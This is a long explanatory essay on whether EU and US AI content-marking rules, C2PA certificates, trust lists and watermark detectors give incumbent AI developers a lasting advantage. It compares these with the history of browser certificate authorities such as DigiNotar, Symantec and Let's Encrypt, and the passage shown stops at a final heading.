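# Do content provenance and watermarking rules entrench incumbent AI developers?

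## Signed records, watermarks and the meaning of entrenchment

Content provenance is a record of how a piece of content was made and what happened to it afterwards. Developers of generative AI attach provenance to their output mainly as metadata, a block of signed facts that travels with the file, or as a watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that matching software can find. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the word "watermark" to thirteenth-century Italian paper mills, where a wire in the mould left a thin line in the damp sheet. Film studios later used digital watermarks to identify who had leaked a copy.

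Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems, large and small, to mark their output so that machines can recognise it. Marking requires keys, certificates and detectors, each controlled by some organisation. If large developers control them, a rule meant to inform the public might also protect those developers from competition. Judging whether it does requires knowing how the marks work, and a single image can illustrate most of this.

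### Making the marks

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, its developer, OpenAI, adds both a signed metadata record and a watermark to the image, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The metadata follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A signed record in that format is called a Content Credential.

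The watermark has to go in first, because it alters the pixels. OpenAI uses SynthID, which was developed by a competitor, Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that changes the finished picture too slightly for a viewer to notice and a matching decoder that detects the change. The encoder needs no access to the model that generated the picture, so one company's watermark can go onto another company's images. The pattern can also carry a payload, a short code that might identify the model. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

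The signed record described in C2PA (2025) has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the picture; a claim that gathers them together; and a signature over the whole. Two assertions are required. One lists what the signer did to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called the hard binding, ties the record to this exact file, in the simplest case through a hash. A hash is a short string computed from the file's bytes, and it changes if even one byte changes.

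The signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. OpenAI keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the signing key with the record to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Without the signing key, nobody can, in practice, produce a matching signature. If a forger retouches the flood picture, the hash in the record no longer matches it, and if the forger then corrects the hash, the signature no longer matches the record.

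Anyone can still generate a pair of keys and write "OpenAI" in the record. To address this, an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate stating that a given key belongs to a named product or company. Software that checks the records keeps a trust list of the CAs whose certificates it accepts. Web browsers use the same system to tell a bank's real site from a fake. C2PA keeps its own list instead of using the browsers' list, and a product has to pass C2PA's conformance programme before a listed CA may issue it a certificate.

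### Checking them

The user now posts the flood image on a social network, which shrinks it to save space. The smaller file has different bytes, so the hard binding fails, and many platforms also drop the metadata. The watermark may survive. Under C2PA's standard, it can hold an identifier that a checking tool uses to fetch a copy of the record stored online. C2PA runs no central store, so this works only if the developer or a third party maintains one.

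A suspicious reader uploads the picture to OpenAI's checking service. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the service's API documentation, shows a sample result for one image. The Content Credential is listed as detected and "trusted", with OpenAI as issuer, "gpt-image" as the model, and a date in July 2026, while the watermark is listed as "not_detected". The result reports the two checks separately and gives no overall verdict. Because the flood picture has passed through the social network, its result would probably show no credential, but would show a watermark if the watermark had survived.

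In C2PA's usage, a "trusted" record is well formed, free from tampering, and signed by someone on a known trust list. To report a detection, OpenAI's service also requires the record to name OpenAI as issuer and include an AI-generation step. A picture with a good credential from a small rival therefore comes back as "not_detected", though the issuer field may still show the rival's name.

A watermark detector gives a statistical answer, and the arithmetic is easiest to see in text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. A watermark key, another secret number, fixes which half of the vocabulary the model should lean towards at each point. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* compares this to a loaded coin: one head means nothing, but hundreds in a row mean a good deal. Nemecek, Jiang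 and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, run a scheme of this type. Whoever has the key counts the favoured tokens, h, in a passage of T tokens, and computes how far the count lies above chance:

z = (h − T/2) / √(T/4)

In a 200-token passage by a human writer, about 100 tokens should fall in the favoured half. A count of 130 gives z = 4.2, just over the cut-off of 4.0 in the original version of the scheme. The same 65% share in a 20-token passage gives z = 1.3, which could easily occur by chance, so the test misses short texts. The test also requires the key, which identifies the favoured tokens.

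Image detectors have a cut-off too, and wherever the operator sets it, some unmarked pictures will be wrongly flagged. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform checking a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a thousand.

### What a result proves

A signed record is stronger evidence than a watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report from Microsoft, reserves full confidence for cases where both the signature and the hash check out. A watermark alone cannot establish that a file is an exact copy of the one the developer marked. But even a valid credential can contain false information, because a signer can lie, and C2PA says explicitly that credentials carry no judgement on whether that information is true. The flood picture could carry a trusted credential and still appear with a caption naming a real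 city. OpenAI tells users of its checking tool that a detected signal does not confirm that content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, and does not identify who made it.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues warn in *AI Watermarking* (2026) that most watermarks can also be forged. Given enough marked samples, an attacker can learn to put the mark on content of their choosing. An offensive image with a company's watermark is therefore poor proof that the company's model produced it. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* treats this as part of a wider class of attacks that make real footage look synthetic and synthetic footage look real. A model can also be involved in a text without having written it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's model, was involved in a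 text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the mark may appear when a person wrote the text and Claude only proofread or translated it.

A missing mark is the weakest evidence of all, because it does not show that a human made the content. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection (2026)* reports a check of 200 images from X that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model had generated. Only 36 of them, or 18%, had a detectable SynthID mark. Most of the others dated from a rollout during which OpenAI was not yet marking everything, so the figure does not measure how well the watermark survives editing. Still, anyone who read "not detected" as "human" would have been wrong about 164 of the 200 images. OpenAI lists other causes of a missing mark, including stripped metadata, heavy cropping and unsupported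 products. Some generators also never mark their output.

### Incumbents and entrenchment

Here, an incumbent is a developer that already has a large share of users, distribution or standard-setting power, such as Google or OpenAI. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and whoever runs it can usually delete the step that adds the marks. A developer's size does not determine whether its models are open. Google and Meta both publish open-weight models, and many small firms sell access to models that they keep on their own servers.

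Entrenchment means a lasting advantage for incumbents that comes from rules or infrastructure rather than better products. If Google's watermark wins customers because it survives cropping better than the alternatives, that is ordinary competition. If a start-up loses a month to compliance work and then carries on as before, the incumbents' advantage did not last. A rule that entrenches incumbents can still be worth having, but that is a separate argument.

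There are four ways in which a marking regime could entrench incumbents, and one way in which it could do the opposite.

The most obvious way these rules could entrench incumbents is through cost. A developer has to build marking into its product, obtain certificates and perhaps keep a detector running, and much of that costs the same for ten thousand users as for a hundred million. A hypothetical €200,000 a year would be a fifth of revenue for a firm that takes in €1 million, and 0.002% for one that takes in €10 billion. Nemecek and colleagues concede that their own proposal for audited watermarks would slow development, particularly at smaller firms and in open-source communities. They also note that marking has become cheap for open models, since Google's text watermark now comes with a free software library, Hugging Face Transformers. Evidence that compliance costs barely vary with firm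 size would support the worry about entrenchment, especially if small developers were pulling products from the EU and giving marking as the reason. The worry would be much weaker if small firms could comply using free libraries and a few days' work.

A company's rivals might also decide whether its credentials are trusted. A credential counts as trusted only if its signer's certificate comes from an authority on a list kept by C2PA, which is governed by an 11-member steering committee that includes OpenAI and Google. On paper, C2PA accepts any certificate authority that meets its published policy, and product makers must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they conform. Committee seats alone don't prove abuse. Qualified applicants whom C2PA had rejected or left waiting would be much stronger evidence, as would requirements that only a large company could meet and that add nothing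 to security. Many small firms on the list, or checking tools that accept certificates from unlisted authorities, would count against the theory that incumbents use the list to keep competitors out.

With watermarks, the point of control is the detector. Detection often requires a secret key, so the public has to rely on the key holder to answer queries, and Fábrega and colleagues note that this operator could give incorrect answers. When Gowal and colleagues wrote, Google offered SynthID's image verification service to trusted testers and an external version of the watermark through partnerships. OpenAI got a partnership, but a ten-person company has less to offer Google in return.

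Developers have a legitimate reason to keep detectors closed, because an attacker with unlimited queries can adjust an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Restricted access alone is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment. The case for entrenchment would be much stronger if a detector's owner gave competitors worse terms than comparable customers, or if platforms and regulators recognised only one or two companies' marks. It would fail if a small developer could run its own detector and have others accept the results.

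Finally, unmarked content might lose its audience. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run on most of the content people share online, across social media, search and the collection of training data. Platforms that check everything could start to favour content they can verify. They would then demote or block posts from generators that leave no recognised mark, giving the people who use those generators a reason to switch. Much of the argument about trust lists and detectors depends on whether this happens, because a place on a list is worth little if nobody consults it.

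Most human-made content also carries no mark, which weakens the theory, because a platform that penalised unmarked content would penalise most of its own users. Marked content could even be at a disadvantage if audiences avoid anything labelled as AI. The best test would compare the reach of the same content with and without a recognised mark. Evidence that platforms strip the records and ignore the watermarks would refute the theory, at least for now.

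The duties might instead bind large firms and leave small or open developers free. Fábrega and colleagues reviewed 43 bills and laws, 42 of them American, up to the start of 2025. Fourteen require the model's provider to mark output, and such bills generally set criteria for which providers they cover, such as the number of users. A provider below the threshold is exempt and can sell unmarked output as a feature. There are hints of demand for unmarked output. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users reacted against a watermark in ChatGPT, and Monash Lens reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over Anthropic's watermark. Neither source shows whether these users switched to another provider, or which one.

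Size thresholds in the statutes or a measurable shift of customers towards unmarked generators would support this reading. A duty that applies to providers of every size, as the EU's does, counts against it, but only if regulators enforce that duty against small providers. Enforcement may well be easier against small firms than against some open developers, because a regulator can send a fine to a ten-person firm that hosts an image generator but has no address for an anonymous uploader of altered weights.

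## Who may sign: C2PA certificates and the trust list

Anyone can write a Content Credential for free. C2PA publishes its specification under a royalty-free licence, and according to C2PA's *FAQs*, developers can implement it without joining the organisation. Free open-source code handles much of the implementation. A five-person company could add that code to its image generator, make a pair of keys and sign its first picture. A checking tool would find the hash and signature valid but wouldn't mark the record as trusted, because the company's certificate wouldn't lead back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

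Some of C2PA's test files, sample images from Adobe, are signed with a test certificate that isn't on the list used by Verify, C2PA's public checking site. C2PA explains that for these images Verify shows readers the message "This Content Credential was issued by an unknown source," even though nothing is wrong with the files. A forger's homemade record would get the same message, so the five-person company needs somebody to vouch for it.

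### From application to certificate

*C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) lists five steps for getting C2PA to vouch for a product: an expression of interest, a legal agreement, an intake form, an assessment and an entry on a public list. Perry, a governance consultant, helped design the conformance programme.

The assessment is probably most of the work. The company fills in a security document about itself, its product and the systems the product relies on, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. It has to describe how it generates and stores its signing key and prevents misuse. Perry and Scouten describe the threats behind these questions, such as a thief signing with a stolen key or an impostor posing as an approved product when requesting a certificate.

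When the programme opened in mid-2025, applicants only had to assert that they met the requirements, so a small firm had to complete paperwork but did not have to pay an auditor. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk in which Perry acknowledged that C2PA did not yet have a way to make companies follow the specification.

This may not last. Perry and Scouten's slides include independent attestation in the programme's next release, tentatively dated to the second quarter of 2026. In Digimarc's 2026 webinar *Beyond the spec*, Dom Guinard of SSL.com, which sells certificates, hoped for auditing close to what web certificates involve. Outside audits would make the trust list more credible, but they would add another fixed cost, which burdens small firms most.

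If the product passes, C2PA issues a conformance letter, and the company takes it to a listed certificate authority. According to SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, the company sends a file with its public key and identifying details. SSL.com then confirms that the business is registered and operating, checks the product that will do the signing, and issues the certificate. The company can't use a certificate it already holds for signing documents or software, because C2PA certificates have had a dedicated type since July 2025.

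Several authorities compete to sell these certificates, which should keep prices down. *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025) dates SSL.com's listing to September 2025, and DigiCert (2025) describes itself as one of the first on the list. But none of them can sell a trusted certificate for a product that C2PA has not approved, so applicants still need C2PA's approval whichever authority they choose.

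The identity checks are difficult for open-source projects for reasons that have little to do with money. Volunteers who share an image model may have no registered business for SSL.com to look up and nobody with the authority to sign C2PA's legal agreement. A foundation or a friendly company could act for them, but the approval would cover one particular product, not every altered copy. And when a model runs on a user's own machine, the signing key can't be hidden from that user.

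Certificates also expire. A picture whose certificate has expired can still pass if the signer obtained a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from a listed timestamping authority that the signature existed at a given time. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the timestamp lets a checker confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if it has since expired or its issuer has revoked it.

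A small developer can pay another company to handle C2PA signing. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, describes a DigiCert service that receives a file, signs it and returns it, with DigiCert managing the keys, the certificate and continued conformance. Shanley writes for DigiCert, which profits if developers think signing is hard, but the duties Shanley lists are real, since a signer has to keep up with changes to both the specification and the conformance requirements. However, a C2PA certificate identifies the application or service that signed the file, so a developer who wants its own name in the record has to add a second, optional signature.

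### Prices and waiting times

The prices are easiest to compare side by side.

| Item | Price | Needed for a trusted signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Free | Yes |
| Conformance assessment | C2PA planned a fee structure after launch | Yes |
| Signing certificate | Each authority sets its own; SSL.com gives one Level 1 certificate free for a year | Yes |
| Timestamps | SSL.com gives 10,000 a year free | Only for records that must outlast the certificate |
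| C2PA membership | $0, $5,000 or $35,000 a year | No |

SSL.com's free tier is meant for small ventures and companies that have not launched yet. It includes ten thousand timestamps a year, or about 27 a day, which would cover a prototype but not an image generator with many users. Beyond that limit, the developer must pay SSL.com's commercial rates or sign pictures without timestamps, and those pictures stop validating once the certificate expires. Still, a start-up can get a trusted Level 1 signature free in its first year, apart from staff time. The argument that marking costs entrench incumbents therefore looks weak at this control point, at least until C2PA introduces fees or audits.

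Delay could matter more. A large developer can keep a lawyer and an engineer on an application for months while its other products earn money, but a start-up that has promised its customers trusted credentials may have to postpone its launch. Neither C2PA's FAQs nor SSL.com's guide gives a typical waiting time.

The best evidence would be the record of who has been approved. C2PA keeps public documentation for the programme on GitHub, and an online explorer lets anyone browse the lists of authorities and approved products. Perry and Scouten's outline of the product list has fields for the company, the kind of product, the file types and the maximum assurance level, but not for company size or whether the code is open source. Counting the entries would therefore not show how small developers are faring.

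*SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, a press release, names Digitality Consulting, Truepic and Vbrick as customers. None of them is a major AI developer, which is a little evidence against the idea that only the largest companies can get certificates. But Truepic sits on C2PA's steering committee and Vbrick is a paying member. Only Digitality Consulting looks much like an outsider, and it also belongs to C2PA, at the free level.

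### Assurance levels

The programme currently grades trusted signatures at two assurance levels, and the authority writes the level into the certificate, where software can read it. A higher level means more confidence that the signature reflects what the product was designed to do. C2PA sets a maximum assurance level for each product, though an individual copy may get a certificate at a lower level. Perry and Scouten's plans include four levels.

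Level 2 requires special hardware to protect the signing key. If a phone keeps its key in ordinary storage, someone who breaks into the phone can copy the key and sign files anywhere. A security chip can hold the key and produce signatures without ever releasing it. To help confirm that the genuine product is requesting the certificate, Level 2 also requires fresh evidence from the device about its own condition, which SSL.com's guide calls dynamic security evidence.

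A company that runs its image generator on servers can usually rent secure key storage from a cloud provider, but a phone app can use only the chips and software interfaces that the phone offers. Google (2025) credits the Level 2 rating of its Pixel 10 camera app to a Google processor, a Google security chip and Android's interfaces for using them. The company also says that Android is, for now, the only platform where a phone app can reach this level (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). A start-up's iPhone camera app could therefore get no further than Level 1, however good its code.

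This gives Google, which develops Android, an advantage beyond advertising, because every rival that wants a Level 2 phone app has to build on interfaces Google designs and can change. Google is also working with C2PA on future levels that would, in its words, "push protections even deeper into hardware". A company that designs its own chips will find those levels easier to meet than one that only writes apps.

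So far, though, the advantage is mostly potential. Level 1 signatures are also trusted, and Level 2 would matter commercially only if a platform or a large customer required it. The most obvious loser is Apple, which isn't a C2PA member but isn't a small developer either. Most AI pictures are made on servers, where Android has no special role, so the developers most exposed are those whose models run on phones.

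In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that he had defeated this protection. His report weakens the security argument for any rule favouring Level 2 signatures. Such a rule would be hard to justify on other grounds if only one platform's owner could help app makers satisfy it.

### Who decides

C2PA's steering committee governs the conformance programme, and a Conformance Task Force administers it. The task force has three co-chairs, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names two of them, Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and Sherif Hanna of Google. The same article announces that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest level, and Hanna co-wrote Google's own announcement. A Google employee therefore helps run a programme that assesses Google's competitors, which a small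 applicant could reasonably dislike, although this doesn't prove that Google had an easier assessment.

A seat on the steering committee costs $35,000 a year, according to the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), the contract that C2PA's members sign. An earlier version set the fee at $27,000. A well-funded start-up could afford either fee, but C2PA (2025) offers steering membership by invitation only.

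The committee began with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the authentication company Truepic. Arm and Intel no longer have seats. C2PA's *Membership* now lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok and the advertising group Publicis alongside the four remaining founders. TikTok moved up to the committee most recently, in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Sony is currently a co-chair, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

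Smaller AI companies belong to C2PA at its lower membership levels. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, is a general member. General members pay $5,000 a year and have access to every working group, but they have no seat on the steering committee. The video generators Runway and Synthesia are contributors, who pay nothing. Contributors may join only the working groups that the steering committee opens to them, and they can't vote when a decision goes to a supermajority vote.

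The steering committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a motion needs 75% of the active voting members, with one vote per company, or nine votes if all 11 are active. Six of the members (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) develop generative AI on a large scale, as does ByteDance, the parent company of a seventh, TikTok. Together, these seven would still need two votes from the other four members (the BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic) to pass a motion. But any three members can block one, so three large developers could keep a requirement in place even if it turned out to be needlessly hard on small applicants.

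Appeals offer outsiders little help. Under the earlier charter, anyone could apparently appeal a steering committee decision in writing to the chair, since the text didn't limit who could appeal or on what grounds. The 2025 charter allows only steering members to appeal, and only over procedural errors. Applicants to the conformance programme have a separate route, because their legal agreement with C2PA provides for mediation and dispute resolution. How useful that is to a five-person company will depend on its cost.

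C2PA can also revoke its approval of both certificate authorities and products, according to Perry and Scouten's slides. Removing a product affects one company, but if C2PA removed an authority, checking tools would stop accepting the certificates it issued, and its blameless customers would need to find another supplier. The steering committee can expel a C2PA member by a 75% vote that excludes that member, but expulsion should not by itself cause a company to lose its certificate, since nobody needs membership to sign.

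Outsiders would find it hard to notice if the committee used these powers unfairly. The public lists include only products that passed, not applicants that failed or are still waiting. Under the charter, members need approval before disclosing project information that C2PA has not made public. An absence of known rejections is therefore weaker evidence of fair treatment than it would be in a more open process.

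### The end of the interim list

C2PA has already changed the terms for everyone once. It added an official trust list to its specification in January 2024, but kept an unofficial internal list until the conformance programme opened. Verify used this interim list to decide which signers to recognise. Guinard recalls that getting onto it was fairly easy, and that critics complained that a signer could impersonate a tool or organisation. So C2PA had a security reason for tightening the rules.

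C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Companies already on it could keep signing until their certificates expired, but C2PA would add no new ones. Anything they signed while a certificate was valid remains valid under the older trust model. But checking tools may ignore that model, and those that still honour it must distinguish the old signatures from the new. An early adopter that did nothing would therefore have its existing pictures treated as less trusted than newly signed ones, and would be unable to sign trusted pictures once its certificates expired.

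The change applied to early signers of every size, and C2PA gave them months of notice. It favoured companies with staff to spare for a second round of work, but this was a temporary burden of the kind any new standard imposes. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation still described Verify as using the interim list. If the documentation was accurate, a newly approved product whose certificate authority had never been on that list could have met every C2PA requirement and still appeared as an unknown source on C2PA's own website.

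### The Nikon revocation

A company can lose its ability to sign within weeks. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Eight days later it confirmed a fault in the feature, and then suspended the service. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, the fault involved the camera's multiple-exposure function and allowed falsified images to get a genuine Nikon signature. Later in September, Nikon told users that it was revoking every certificate it had issued for the feature.

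The revocation affected honest photographers as well as forgers. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports Nikon's warning that the credentials on these images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Someone who had taken a real photograph in the first week of September lost that proof and had no way to get new credentials for the picture.

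Yet the revocation only worked where checking tools applied it. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that the checking tools needed changes too. Even the cameras could be out of date, since Nikon's manual warns that a camera will go on displaying a revoked certificate as valid until it connects to Nikon's online service.

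Part of the difficulty is that revocation usually applies only to later signatures. If a thief steals a key in June, a checker can reject what the thief signs afterwards and use timestamps to preserve the signatures from May. But Nikon needed every checker to reject earlier pictures that had looked valid on the day the camera signed them.

Nikon revoked its own certificates, for a good reason, and it is a large manufacturer and a general member of C2PA, so the case is a poor example of rivals shutting out a competitor. But it shows how much a signer has at stake. Nikon could go on selling cameras while it repaired the feature. A small company that sells only an image generator, to customers who require trusted credentials, might not survive a similar suspension. If C2PA or an authority ever revoked such a company's certificate by mistake, a quick appeal would matter far more to the company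 than the annual fee.

### Choosing another list

The complaint about gatekeeping predates the conformance programme. The World Privacy Forum, in a report that did not review the programme, says that under C2PA's trust model, certified authorities decide whether trust signals are valid. It adds that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself count against content. If this is right, the five-person company is at a disadvantage whether or not it signs its pictures, because signed ones come from an "unknown source" and unsigned ones look suspicious.

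C2PA points out that nobody has to use its list. Anyone may sign, and anyone who builds a checking tool may decide which signers to trust. But to get C2PA's approval as a conforming checker, a tool must refer to the C2PA list when it decides whether a signature is valid. It can also show results from another list, but it can't replace C2PA's list with that one. How much the freedom to choose matters depends on whether anyone has built an alternative list that checkers use.

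The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, has set up a list of verified news publishers with Project Origin, one of the groups behind C2PA. The list lets readers confirm that a BBC photograph came from the BBC. It began with the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and according to the IPTC it now also includes Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and several others. Truepic was the only certificate authority at first. The IPTC then added GlobalSign, and it now supports any organisational certificate that complies with C2PA's rules. It publishes the list as a file that any checking tool can load.

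A group outside C2PA's committee can publish its own list, choose its own members and widen its choice of certificate authorities, which counts in C2PA's favour. Getting checkers to use the list is harder. The IPTC runs a demonstration site that checks images against its list, and promises to work with the makers of other tools "to gain widespread acceptance". Signed pictures are also scarce. In a survey of 6,845 images reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 had a C2PA record, and 13 of those passed against the trust list the survey used.

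The publishers' list also serves a different purpose from C2PA's. SSL.com's *C2PA* product page describes two signatures that a file can contain. The first is compulsory and identifies the tool that made the record, and checkers compare it with C2PA's list. The second is optional and identifies the person or organisation behind the content. The IPTC's list applies to the second, which sits inside the record that the first one seals. A publisher therefore needs a C2PA certificate, either its own or its software supplier's, before its place on the IPTC's list is useful, according to SSL.com's guide.

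The tool's signature matters most for an AI developer because it identifies the generator. The IPTC's example doesn't show how to avoid relying on C2PA for that signature. Small developers could still publish a list of their own generators and ask checkers to accept it alongside C2PA's. But they would lack a well-known participant like the BBC, which was on the IPTC's list from the start and has a seat on C2PA's steering committee.

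## What the history of web certificates shows

Web browsers have kept lists of trusted certificate authorities for about three decades, and C2PA built its own list on the same model. That history therefore shows what happens when a few large companies decide whose certificates are trusted.

In this comparison, browser makers correspond to C2PA's steering committee, and website owners to AI developers.

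### Getting onto a browser's list

Browser makers keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust, called a root store. If a website's certificate doesn't lead back to an authority in the root store, the visitor sees a security warning. Few site owners will therefore buy certificates from an authority that is missing from a major browser's root store.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sets out in its root store policy how a certificate authority becomes trusted. The authority generates its root key in front of an auditor. Outside auditors then examine its operations against either the WebTrust criteria or the European ETSI standards, and repeat the audit at least once a year for as long as Mozilla trusts the key. Mozilla decides on applications through a public process and charges no fee.

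The audits, guarded premises and round-the-clock staff still cost money. The founders of Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, at first considered buying a root certificate that browsers already trusted. They estimated the price at $1 million to $8 million, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt* (2019).

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets similar entry terms and adds some others. From September 2027, for instance, each owner may normally have only two roots on Chrome's list. Google also weighs an authority's value to Chrome users against the risk of trusting it, and judges value mainly by how much the authority's certificates are used. An authority with millions of customers can show such use more easily than a newcomer.

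Authorities and browser makers write the industry's baseline rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker decides which authorities to include on its own list. Mozilla can remove an authority "at any time and for any reason", and it need not explain why it rejected an applicant. Google likewise acts at its "sole discretion".

Outsiders can at least see how Mozilla uses this power. Mozilla discusses applications in public, announces when it removes a certificate authority for misconduct, and lets anyone who objects to a decision appeal to a Firefox committee. C2PA publishes only the names it has approved.

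### Two removals

In June 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, an interim report from the security firm Fox-IT, counted 531 fraudulent certificates in the names of Google, Facebook, the CIA and others. Someone who controls a network can use a fake Google certificate to pose as Google and read what users send. That August, computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, received a fake Google certificate.

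DigiNotar had found the first forgeries on 19 July and revoked them without telling Mozilla. The affair became public in late August, after Chrome warned an Iranian user about a problem with Google's certificate. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons why a partial block wasn't enough: DigiNotar had kept quiet, nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had immediately reported a similar incident, and Mozilla had kept it on the list.

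The Dutch government asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's programme, because the government's security team believed the hackers hadn't compromised them. Mozilla agreed. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla stopped trusting those certificates as well.

Regular tests and audits by a security firm had not prevented any of this. Fox-IT found a weak password, unpatched web servers and no antivirus software on the DigiNotar machines it examined. High prices had not ensured security either. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, replying to comments on the announcement, said that DigiNotar's certificates cost about a thousand euros.

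One commenter accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner and hurting innocent site owners who had bought DigiNotar's certificates. Veditz answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. An AI developer that C2PA turned away would have a harder time finding another list that checking tools use.

Symantec was too big to remove in a week, as DigiNotar had been. In January 2015 its brands, which included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, accounted for more than 30% of valid web certificates, according to the proposal Google published in March 2017. Google had been investigating Symantec for two months by then, and the number of suspect certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, a figure Symantec called misleading. Google also found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue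 certificates without proper supervision.

Google first proposed shortening the life of Symantec's certificates in stages. The stricter final plan, set out in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), was for Chrome to reject the oldest certificates from April 2018 and, from October 2018, all certificates issued by Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the outcome as a consensus among browser makers.

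Because of its size, Symantec got time that DigiNotar did not. Google had a practical reason for the delay, since rejecting so many certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web and taught users to ignore warnings. The danger was also less immediate than it had been in Iran. Even so, a browser maker pushed one of the largest certificate sellers out of the market in under two years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever controls a trust list will use it to protect established sellers.

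Small authorities were not the main winners, though. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 consistently popular websites. Between January 2018 and January 2019, the number using Symantec, GeoTrust or Thawte certificates fell from 17,215 to 561, while the number using DigiCert rose from 7,419 to 20,811. In the public discussion of Google's proposal, one site owner complained about losing StartCom, which charged less than a tenth of what the big American authorities did. Google had earlier distrusted StartCom for lying about its business ties.

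Google had its own interests in the dispute. It had launched a root authority, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, the month the Symantec investigation began. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many of Google's certificates relied on a GeoTrust root. The final plan exempted a few authorities that operated under Symantec's roots but had independent management and audits. None of this shows that Google was wrong about Symantec, whose failures were well documented, but C2PA's applicants are also judged by companies that compete with them.

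### Two nonprofits try to get in

CAcert, a volunteer organisation, was giving away certificates more than a decade before Let's Encrypt. Its members met in person to check one another's identity documents. The public record of its application to Mozilla, *CAcert root cert inclusion into browser*, dates from 2003. Mozilla closed it as invalid about three years later.

According to a notice on Launchpad, a site where software projects track bugs, CAcert's own auditor withdrew its application to Mozilla until the organisation could complete its audit satisfactorily. Mozilla had not rejected CAcert on the merits, but CAcert never got into the major browsers.

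The obstacle was the audit, rather than a fee or, judging by the record, a hostile competitor. An audit requires documented procedures, secure premises and people who answer for both, which a group of volunteers has trouble supplying. The volunteers behind an open-source image model would face much the same difficulty if C2PA started to require outside audits.

Let's Encrypt was also a nonprofit, but it had money and powerful backers. People from Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, created it, and Mozilla and Cisco were among its first sponsors. By 2018 it was spending about $3 million a year.

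Let's Encrypt also began issuing certificates before browsers trusted its own root. In October 2014 IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted, agreed to cross-sign for Let's Encrypt, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust's root would also trust Let's Encrypt's certificates. Most browsers therefore accepted the first one, in September 2015. The last major root store admitted Let's Encrypt's own root only in August 2018. ISRG (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, says it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust.

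A newcomer would find that route harder today, because Mozilla and Google each now require their approval before a certificate authority on their list cross-signs for one that isn't.

Let's Encrypt could afford to give certificates away because it automated the checking. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code. The program publishes the code at an agreed address on the site or in the domain's public records. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, whoever made the request controls the domain, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate without any employee taking part. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires, normally after 90 days.

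### Prices, shares and encrypted pages

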